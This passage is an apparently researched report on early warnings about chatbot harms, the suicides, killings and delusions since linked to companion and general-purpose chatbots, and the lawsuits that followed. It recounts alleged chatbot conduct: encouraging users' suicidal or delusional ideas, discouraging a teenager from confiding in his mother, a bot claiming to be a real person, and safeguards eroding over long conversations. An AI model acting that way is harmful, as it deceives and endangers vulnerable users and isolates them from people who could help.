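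The team offered developers a checklist for releasing a model rather than calling for a ban. The steps included deciding who the audience was, testing for likely harms and giving users a way to report problems. For a small public demonstration, the team suggested an age limit and a cap on the number of users. They intended the checklist to block useful research only "in extreme circumstances". Google had been more cautious in 2020, when it cited safety as a reason for not offering a public demonstration of its chatbot Meena.

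### Observed risks and anticipated ones

In 2017, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues listed users' mental and emotional wellbeing among the main safety problems for chatbots in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, and named Woebot as a product that vulnerable people might rely on. They wrote that safety failures could have "life-threatening repercussions", and that a chatbot must recognise when a user is vulnerable, monitor their condition and act accordingly.

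Their experiments were about other things, including prejudice in training data and leaks of private information, but one result is relevant to a crisis. A chatbot trained on film discussions replied to "Inside Out is really funny" by agreeing that the film was hilarious. When the researchers left one letter out of "Inside", it replied that it hadn't found the film funny. Someone typing in distress may make plenty of spelling mistakes that a human reader would barely notice.

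In December 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalogue of 21 risks. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". "Anticipated" meant that more work was needed to establish how likely the risk was and when it would matter.

They marked harm from bad medical or legal advice as observed, citing Nabla's simulated patient. Nabla had observed a harmful reply, but no patient had acted on it, so the "observed" risk was still partly a forecast.

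Weidinger and colleagues marked all the risks closest to companionship as anticipated. One was that people would rely too much on a chatbot that seemed human. In their example, an anxious, sad user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. Another risk was that a chatbot could exploit users' trust to draw out private feelings, which a company might then use to build addictive products. Weidinger and colleagues also described a suicidal user who asks a factual question about methods and gets an accurate answer instead of a helpline number. Filters against false statements would not prevent this, because the answer is true.

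Two of their arguments apply well beyond their examples. They suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time might be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it. This fits what had happened with Siri and Alexa in the laboratory. They also cited research showing that people respond socially to humanlike chatbots even when they know they are talking to a program. If so, telling users that a chatbot is a machine, as the European Commission had proposed that spring, would not be enough to prevent attachment.

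Weidinger and colleagues cautiously labelled this risk "anticipated", although it was already possible. They wrote that language models might one day enable "companionship agents", but by late 2021 Replika had millions of users and was already using a language model. They worked on their catalogue of risks from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and left out those that depended on specific applications, which may explain why they didn't examine Replika.

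### OpenAI's rules for companion chatbots

OpenAI had already turned some of these concerns into rules. After it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it reviewed their apps before launch. Its guidelines called healthcare "high stakes", as Nabla's team noted. A user quotes the section on companionship in *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. That section banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots. It held "general friendship bots" to a very high standard, which they could meet, for instance, by reliably keeping the conversation to a few set topics. Someone who appears to have worked for OpenAI wrote in the thread that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". The guidelines suggested that an app that only gave answers from a prepared file was "almost-always approvable", according to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*.

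OpenAI's documentation listed the dangers behind these rules, including replies that damage a user's self-esteem or encourage self-harm, according to a passage quoted in another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*. An unsigned answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API* gives another reason for refusing open-ended chatbots, the risk of "people becoming attached".

Some developers thought the rules made no sense. One argued in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that nobody would be misled by a character in a game, and suspected that OpenAI had banned romance only to avoid bad publicity. The developer had a point about false information, since players don't usually take medical advice from game characters. The argument is weaker for attachment, because people can become deeply attached to characters they know are fictional.

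The rules did not keep GPT-3 out of all companion chatbots. Maples and colleagues, who surveyed students using Replika in late 2021, describe the chatbot as "GPT3-enabled", so it seems to have either met the requirements or avoided them.

OpenAI loosened its controls in stages. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 but kept its review of apps (AIwire, *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released*, 2021). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that developers no longer had to wait for approval from 25 October 2022, or register their apps from 9 November. OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, later that month.

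OpenAI said it had loosened its rules because its safeguards had improved. When it dropped the waiting list, it said it would allow more uses as they improved further, and in November 2022 it replaced registration with a mix of automated and manual monitoring. The changelog doesn't mention companion chatbots, so it doesn't show when or why OpenAI lifted the bar on friendship. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes a narrower rule from January 2024, which barred custom chatbots made for "fostering romantic companionship" from the GPT Store.

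The change made sense for most apps, since staff can't review every summarising tool by hand. But monitoring for policy violations is a poor substitute for review when the danger is attachment, because a lonely person can talk to a chatbot for five hours a night without either the person or the developer violating any policy.

### How specific were the warnings?

The warning that a chatbot might agree with a user who suggested self-harm has held up best. Dinan and colleagues explained how this could happen and why filtering out offensive words wouldn't prevent it, and Nabla had already seen GPT-3 do it. Researchers had also repeatedly tested how assistants responded to people in crisis, but most of those assistants misheard people or had no advice to give. These tests could not show how a fluent chatbot would behave after weeks of conversation with the same person.

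Dependence was the oldest and least precise of the concerns. Weizenbaum and Turkle raised it, as did OpenAI in its rules, but none said how much use was too much or what share of users would reach that point.

The warnings were also vague about timing. Nobody gave a date or a probability for the first death linked to a chatbot. In the 2021 catalogue, "anticipated" could have meant within a year or within ten, though the catalogue was meant to exclude risks that depended on capabilities several years away. The warnings were no more precise about scale. The Siri study noted that rare harms add up across hundreds of millions of users, but it was about medical questions, and nobody seems to have done the same calculation for emotional dependence.

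The largest gap in these warnings was about general-purpose assistants. Researchers tested Siri and Alexa mainly for wrong or missing information, and discussed attachment mainly in connection with companions and therapy. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its rules, which restricted apps designed for friendship. Few people considered that someone might open an assistant for homework help and end up telling it things they had told nobody else. The closest example is the user in DeepMind's catalogue who asks for a therapist or a friend, since that could happen whatever the chatbot was built for.

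It's also easy to give the warnings too much credit, because a list of 21 risks is likely to include some that come true, and Weidinger and colleagues did not rank theirs. They also spread the dangers to a suicidal user across three categories, with the accurate answer about suicide methods under information hazards, Nabla's simulated patient under misinformation, and the chatbot posing as a therapist under human-computer interaction.

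## Which deaths and injuries have since been linked to chatbots?

In December 2021, DeepMind's researchers labelled the risks of companionship "anticipated". That same month, a 19-year-old Replika user broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Since then, families, police and journalists have linked chatbots to the deaths of at least 20 users and to several killings of other people.

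"Linked to" means that someone who knows about the conversations thinks they may have played a part. Whether the chatbot caused the death is a separate and harder question. Most of the detail comes from lawsuits, and lawyers choose the worst messages they can find.

### Companion chatbots

Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor intruder, had joined Replika about three weeks before the break-in and created a chatbot girlfriend called Sarai. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, over 200 a day. When he wrote that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. This was a clear case of the yea-sayer effect, which Dinan and colleagues had described five months earlier.

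Chail hurt nobody, and a judge later sentenced him to nine years. Before he joined Replika, he had applied for jobs that would bring him close to the royal family, so the chatbot seems to have encouraged a plan he already had.

The first death to get wide attention was in Belgium. In March 2023, a widow told the newspaper La Libre that her husband, a man in his thirties, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. According to the chat logs she shared, he came to believe that AI would save the planet if he sacrificed himself. Eliza went along with this and wrote that the two of them would live together in paradise. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations.

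Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was adding helpful text beneath discussions of unsafe topics. A Vice journalist then tested the app and still got it to produce very harmful material about suicide.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. About ten months earlier, he had started using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to characters made by other users. He used it for role play from the start and spent most of his time with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says that he became withdrawn and gave up basketball. His parents arranged for him to see a therapist, but they didn't know how much the chatbot mattered to him.

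In the chat logs, when Setzer mentioned suicide, the character at one point told him not to talk like that. Garcia alleges that in other exchanges it brought the subject up again and failed to direct him to help. In their last conversation, it asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". Because Setzer had told the character that he was thinking of killing himself, the line has a very different meaning than it would in an ordinary love story. A filter for dangerous words would still pass it.

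Character.AI had one safeguard, a notice above each chat stating that everything the characters said was made up. The European Commission had roughly this protection in mind for chatbots in 2021, but the notice didn't stop Setzer from becoming attached. At the time, the app had no pop-up to send suicidal users to a helpline.

When Garcia sued in October 2024, the company said it was heartbroken. It announced better detection of messages about self-harm, a different model for users under 18 and reminders about time spent on the app. A year later it barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

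Other families sued Character.AI. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado had died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer, after confiding in a chatbot based on a video game character. Her family alleges that other characters drew her into sexual conversations. In Texas, the mother of a 17-year-old alleges that when he complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Nobody died in that case. Character.AI and its founders settled with families in four states in January 2026.

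One death linked to a companion chatbot was an accident. In March 2025, a 76-year-old man who had begun to have episodes of confusion set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real and given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying for a train and died of his injuries.

### Tessa, a support chatbot

The best-known failure of a support chatbot involved no known death. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that taught people to feel better about their bodies. In spring 2023 the charity was about to close its helpline, which was run by staff and volunteers, and many users expected Tessa to replace it. The charity suspended Tessa at the end of May because users reported that it had given them dieting advice.

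*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) summarises complaints that Tessa repeatedly recommended losing weight, restricting calories and weighing oneself often. Doctors give some patients this advice, but it can be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

Salmani and Lewis call Tessa a rule-based chatbot, which would make its failure striking. But Cass, which ran the software, told reporters that it had added a generative question-and-answer feature in 2022. The charity said it hadn't known about the change. An earlier trial with about 700 women found that the scripted version reduced their worries about weight and shape. If Cass's account is right, that evidence no longer applied to the version people used in 2023.

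Tessa's failure also came to light quickly, because a user could see that the advice was wrong, take a screenshot and post it.

### Adam Raine

The fullest account of Adam Raine's case is the *First Amended Complaint* that the law firm Edelson PC filed in San Francisco for his parents. Adam, who was 16, at first used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks. In September 2024 he asked it about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and in October about the driving rules for teenagers. He also asked which degree he would need to become a doctor.

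Late that autumn he asked why he felt lonely and bored but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore the feeling with him. A kind teacher might have done the same, though probably not every night for months. In December he wrote that knowing he could kill himself calmed him. ChatGPT assured him that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

The lawyers allege that his use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April, and that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. He told it about several suicide attempts. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, it asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space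 the first place where someone actually sees you." The lawyers also allege that it gave him detailed information about methods and offered to help with a note. He died on 11 April, about seven months after he started using it for schoolwork.

Several safeguards did operate. ChatGPT often suggested that he seek help, but it kept talking, and at least once it resisted answering a question until he gave a different reason for asking. OpenAI's software scored messages for signs of self-harm. It allegedly flagged 377 of them, 23 with more than 90% confidence, and the rate rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. The lawyers say nobody at OpenAI intervened.

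The lawyers blame changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model. They write that in 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told it to give users who raised the subject space "to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. The lawyers see this as a way to keep people using the product. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide written for a workshop of AI companies and mental health experts, supports a more charitable reading, since it points out that cutting off someone in a crisis can itself do harm. But a model that has to keep talking must also be able to respond well over months of conversation, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

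OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. The family's complaint supports the last point, since it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

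Both sides' numbers need careful reading. The lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but chatbots write long replies, and a message that recommends a suicide helpline also counts as a mention. OpenAI cites a hundred referrals, which is few compared with 300 chats a day. Even if every referral had answered a flagged message, only about a quarter of the flagged messages would have received one.

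### Other deaths linked to ChatGPT

In November 2025, two groups of lawyers sued OpenAI over four more suicides that summer, of men and boys aged 17 to 48. In one case, the family of a 26-year-old alleges that ChatGPT told him it would alert the authorities only to imminent and specific plans. He later described such a plan, and no alert followed. The 48-year-old had been in hospital with psychosis after heavy use of ChatGPT, then went back to it and stopped therapy. The family of a 23-year-old with a new master's degree alleges that ChatGPT sent him approving messages in his last hours.

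Some of the conversations are less damning. A 29-year-old woman who died in February 2025 had used ChatGPT for months as a therapist called Harry. It advised her to get more help, but it had no way to alert anyone else. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother sued in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died.

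Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and led him towards the idea that a good person is bound to suffer. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. In late March, Mathias allegedly asked whether he should kill himself, and ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

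Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, far less than Adam Raine's four hours a day. People can hide distress from their parents and the police, so the lack of a known history doesn't prove he was well. But if the account is accurate, a case like this can happen without heavy use or an earlier crisis. He died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and begun estimating users' ages.

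Some of the deaths linked to chatbots were not suicides. In October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She had complained that the medicine slowed her thinking. A 19-year-old man died of an overdose in May 2025 after years of asking ChatGPT about recreational drugs. These cases fit the early warnings about medical advice from assistants, though ChatGPT could allegedly produce a personal plan lasting several weeks, while Siri had mostly offered web pages.

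### Delusions and violence

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, started using Google's assistant Gemini in 2025 for help with writing and shopping. He wrote that its voice feature was "kind of creepy" and "way too real", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). He died by suicide on 2 October, after about two months of use.

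Gavalas's father alleges in a lawsuit that Gemini convinced his son that it was conscious and in love with him, that he had to free it from captivity, and that his father was a foreign agent (ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*). In the final four days, it allegedly sent Gavalas to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport and leave no witnesses, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The attack, which would have put strangers at risk too, didn't happen. The father alleges that Gemini then urged his son to kill himself.

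Some chatbot users have killed other people. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother in Connecticut and then himself. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT had told him that his fears were justified. A psychologist testified in court that a Maine man who killed his wife that February had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and thought she had become part machine. Severe delusions can lead to violence without any chatbot, and the Maine man's heavy use may have been a symptom of his illness as well as possibly making it worse.

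In other violent cases, the attacker seems to have used the chatbot mainly to look up information. The man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing, and the widow of one victim has sued OpenAI. The mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026, which left eight people dead, raised the question of what a company should do with what it knows about a user. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan.

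Some people with delusions survived and hurt no one else. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Two more people who sued in October 2026 say that months of conversation left them psychotic. One had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and the other had wanted reliable information. Tech Justice Law says both are now recovering.

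### What the cases have in common

| User | Age | Chatbot | What use began with | Reported length of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | 19 | Replika | Companionship | About three weeks |
| Belgian man | Thirties | Chai | Worry about the climate | Six weeks |
| Setzer | 14 | Character.AI | Role play | About ten months |
| Raine | 16 | ChatGPT | Schoolwork | Seven months |
| Gavalas | 36 | Gemini | Writing and shopping | About two months |
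| Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | Schoolwork | About three years, with the philosophical conversations in the last three months |

In all six cases the user kept coming back for weeks or months, so the early one-sentence tests of Siri and its rivals would have missed most of what these families describe. Users of general-purpose assistants typically started with practical tasks and later began confiding in the chatbot, while users of companion chatbots came to talk to a character from the start.

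The chatbot's agreement with the user is the most consistent feature of these cases. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, analysed transcripts from several of them as literary scholars would analyse a story. They found that the chatbots accepted and built on what users said, as improvising actors do, but never resisted it, as actors also do to create tension. The chatbot and the user also took on familiar roles, such as a brilliant inventor with an AI assistant, or a misunderstood young person with one loyal friend. The second pairing can isolate the user, because the story depends on nobody else understanding them.

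Roine and colleagues argue that these mechanisms are present in every conversation with such chatbots. If so, the mechanisms alone can't explain why a few users died and hundreds of millions didn't.

It is harder to tell whether a chatbot contributed to someone's isolation. The logs in the Raine case are direct evidence of the chatbot's behaviour, and they allegedly show ChatGPT discouraging Adam Raine from confiding in his mother. When relatives report only that someone withdrew from friends while using a chatbot more, the withdrawal may have come first, since many users of companion chatbots were lonely before they started.

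Safeguards often weakened as conversations went on, or appeared without changing their course. An experiment by Salmani and Lewis gives some support for this pattern. They had an automated user press three freely available models with harmful requests, and the share of safe replies fell from at least 85% at the start to between 15% and 44% by the end of long chats.

The cases otherwise vary a lot. The users who died were aged 13 to 76. Some had a serious diagnosis, and others had no known history of mental illness. Romance was central in the cases of Setzer and Gavalas but absent from the accounts of Raine and Habib. Some chatbots allegedly encouraged suicide, while Harry recommended getting help. None of these deaths involved a purely scripted chatbot, but far fewer people were using those when most of the deaths happened.

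### How cases come to light

Relatives usually find the conversations when they get into the dead person's phone or computer. Adam Raine's parents found his this way, and his father told the Senate that they had found out only "by chance". The parents of the woman who talked to Harry took five months to find hers. The Habib family waited three months for information from investigators in Lebanon before they found American lawyers.

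A case can be lost at each of these steps. The person may have lived alone, deleted the chats or had a password nobody could guess. The family may not think to look, may prefer privacy or may live where suing an American company is impractical. Lawyers then choose which cases to bring, and shocking messages make a stronger case than bland, unhelpful ones. The public list therefore probably misses many deaths and makes the typical conversation look worse than it was. It also over-represents Americans and young people whose parents went through their devices.

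Publicity also affects the list. The Colorado girl died before Setzer did, but her family sued almost a year after his mother did. Once one family's story is in the news, others know what to look for, so reported cases can rise partly because more people are looking. By December 2026, Focal News had counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight states also sued on a single day that October, over alleged harms ranging from suicide and delusions to bad tax advice. Lawsuits are a poor measure of how many people were harmed, since several can concern the same death and many don't involve a death at all.

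Cases in which a chatbot helped are even less likely to appear on the list. If someone decides to live after a conversation with ChatGPT, there is no death to report or sue over, and the person may never mention it. The list can show that certain kinds of harm are possible, but not how often they happen or whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### Many more users

The number of people who could be harmed has also grown. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025, and over 900 million by February 2026, the last figure according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

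Growth in users alone probably doesn't explain the timing of the deaths. Almost all the publicly known deaths linked to ChatGPT happened in 2025 or later, although it already had well over 100 million weekly users in early 2024. People may have begun to use it more intimately, newer models may have been more agreeable or better at remembering personal details, and families may have started to look for a link. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the list of cases is too incomplete to show how much each contributed.

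Teenagers took to these products quickly. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About half used one at least a few times a month, which is a better measure of exposure.

Saltz and Leibowicz cite an estimate that up to one in eight American adolescents use chatbots for mental health support. The United States has roughly 25 million people aged 12 to 17, so that would be up to about three million. Many of these adolescents use general-purpose assistants, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as the default therapist for many people in crisis, although their makers did not design them for this.

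## What have the courts decided?

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets and state attorneys general's websites. The only substantive ruling Moen found came in May 2025, when a federal judge let most of a mother's claims against Character.AI go ahead. The two sides settled before a jury heard the evidence.

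### What a family has to prove

American families who sue over a death usually bring a wrongful-death claim, which lets relatives recover money when someone else's wrongful act caused the death. They therefore have to prove a wrongful act first. Families suing chatbot companies have mostly relied on four kinds:

| Claim | What the family must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm |
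| Strict product liability | The chatbot is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused the harm |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the harm |
| Deceptive trade practices | The company misled people or treated them unfairly, and this caused a loss |

The family has to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. Under strict liability, even a careful company can lose, but strict liability applies only to products, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is one.

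Negligence depends heavily on foreseeability. In Florida, a company owes a duty of care when its activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and it can control that risk. But courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. The main exception is for people and institutions that take custody of someone, such as a hospital that admits a patient.

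Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The parents usually have to show that their teenager's death would not have happened without a particular defect or careless act, not just that the teenager talked to a chatbot about suicide before dying. A claim about a missing warning fails if they would not have read the warning or already knew about the danger.

The early belief that chatbots were harmless can therefore help either side. Parents who shared it can argue that a warning would have told them something new, while a company can argue that it could not have foreseen a danger that doctors and regulators had also missed.

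### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of the defendants' arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, in an order signed on 20 May 2025. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a valid claim, so Conway made no finding on whether the app had harmed Setzer.

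Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son, but argued that they owed him a duty of care like a custodian's because they controlled the app. Conway found no legal authority for that argument. She accepted a broader one, that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI to the public and were in a position to control that risk.

Conway then had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. One had rejected a claim that a video game inspired a player to stab someone, and another had rejected a similar claim about Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when an injured man alleged that its design distracted a driver. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or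 expressions in it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting tools, and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering.

This distinction is hard to apply to a generative chatbot. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. A tendency to agree with users is arguably one too, if it results from how a company trained its model, but it reaches the user only as words. One character asked Setzer to come home to it. Garcia's lawyers could call that line the product of a design that imitates affection, and the company's lawyers could call it dialogue in a story. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which was enough for the claims to survive at that stage.

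The defendants also made a more ambitious free-speech argument, that Character.AI's users had a right to receive its output, much as players have a right to play video games. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that many precedents favored the company, since courts had repeatedly dismissed claims that films, games or other media led someone to suicide or murder.

Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech." She wrote that the defendants had listed things that chatbots resemble without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She drew on a hypothetical from Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a social media company has a language model determine which posts are "hateful"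 and remove them.

Free-speech advocates dislike this part of the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis "cursory" and notes that courts had barred similar claims against other media for decades. They have a point about users, who may value a chatbot's stories whether or not anyone intended each sentence. But full protection for chatbot output, a question Conway left open, could make it very hard to hold a company responsible when its chatbot's messages persuade a user to die by suicide.

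Garcia lost one claim, for intentionally causing her emotional distress. In Conway's court, such a claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must target the plaintiff or happen in front of her. The conduct in this case all happened on her son's phone, without her knowledge.

*Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that Judge Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately. No higher court therefore reviewed her reasoning, which doesn't bind other judges. Goldman warned in his blog post on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

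### The settlements and Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Google and the two founders joined the settlement, and court documents showed that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as KEYT reported.

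The parties took most of the year to finish the agreements. Moen reports that a California probate court approved a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants" in July, and that a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Four days later, Garcia filed to dismiss her case with prejudice, so she can't bring the same claims again. By 25 October, families in New York, Colorado and Texas had also ended their suits with prejudice. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket.

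On 12 October, the day after the referee's approval, Character.AI's maker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company plans to wind the platform down if nobody buys the business.

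The lawsuits probably weren't the main reason for Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without the lawsuits. But the company told the court that "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had added to its problems, and the liabilities and regulatory attention may also have put off investors who could have covered its losses.

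Bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims have to compete with its other creditors. On 14 October a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. They alleged that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

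### The private suits against OpenAI and Google

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. National Law Review's *The Dark Side of AI* (2025) quotes their claim that his suicide was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". If a jury agreed, it would be finding that the death was foreseeable and not a freak accident. By late October 2026, no court had found OpenAI liable in the case.

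Other families soon sued too. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which had represented Garcia, filed seven suits against OpenAI that November, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Many of the California suits now belong to a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, where one judge can handle questions the cases share, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect dozens of families, but each keeps its own claim and would still have to prove what caused its loss.

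Lawyers have also begun to use arguments from outside product law. In May 2026 the family of the 19-year-old who died of an overdose accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and asked the court to pause its health service, ChatGPT Health, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). The parents of the woman with epilepsy made a similar accusation in October, as Law360 reported. This argument lets families rely on existing rules about who may give medical treatment, but a court would first have to decide that a program which answers questions is practising medicine. In other October suits, Tech Justice Law and its partners alleged manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide, which seem harder to prove than carelessness.

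Google faces claims over its own chatbot and over another company's. In the Gavalas case, the father is suing it over its assistant, Gemini. In Garcia's case, Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and had only invested in the company and supplied it with computing services. Conway still let the claims against Google proceed, because Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google and that the app couldn't have run without Google's specialised hardware. A company that supplies the model or computing power for someone else's companion chatbot may therefore have to defend itself in court too.

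### The state suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges in its 83-page complaint that ChatGPT has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. They accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance (Novak Jones, 2026, *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, Reuters). They want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

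States have an easier task than families in one respect, since they don't normally have to prove that the product caused a particular death. A state can show that a company deceived consumers by comparing what the company said about safety with what it knew. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states point to the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, and warnings from whistleblowers. A similar approach had recently won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

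The eight states that sued OpenAI on the same day share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight separate judgments that ChatGPT is dangerous. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, while 42 attorneys general of both parties took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. None of the state suits had led to a ruling by 25 October.

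### How the companies defend themselves

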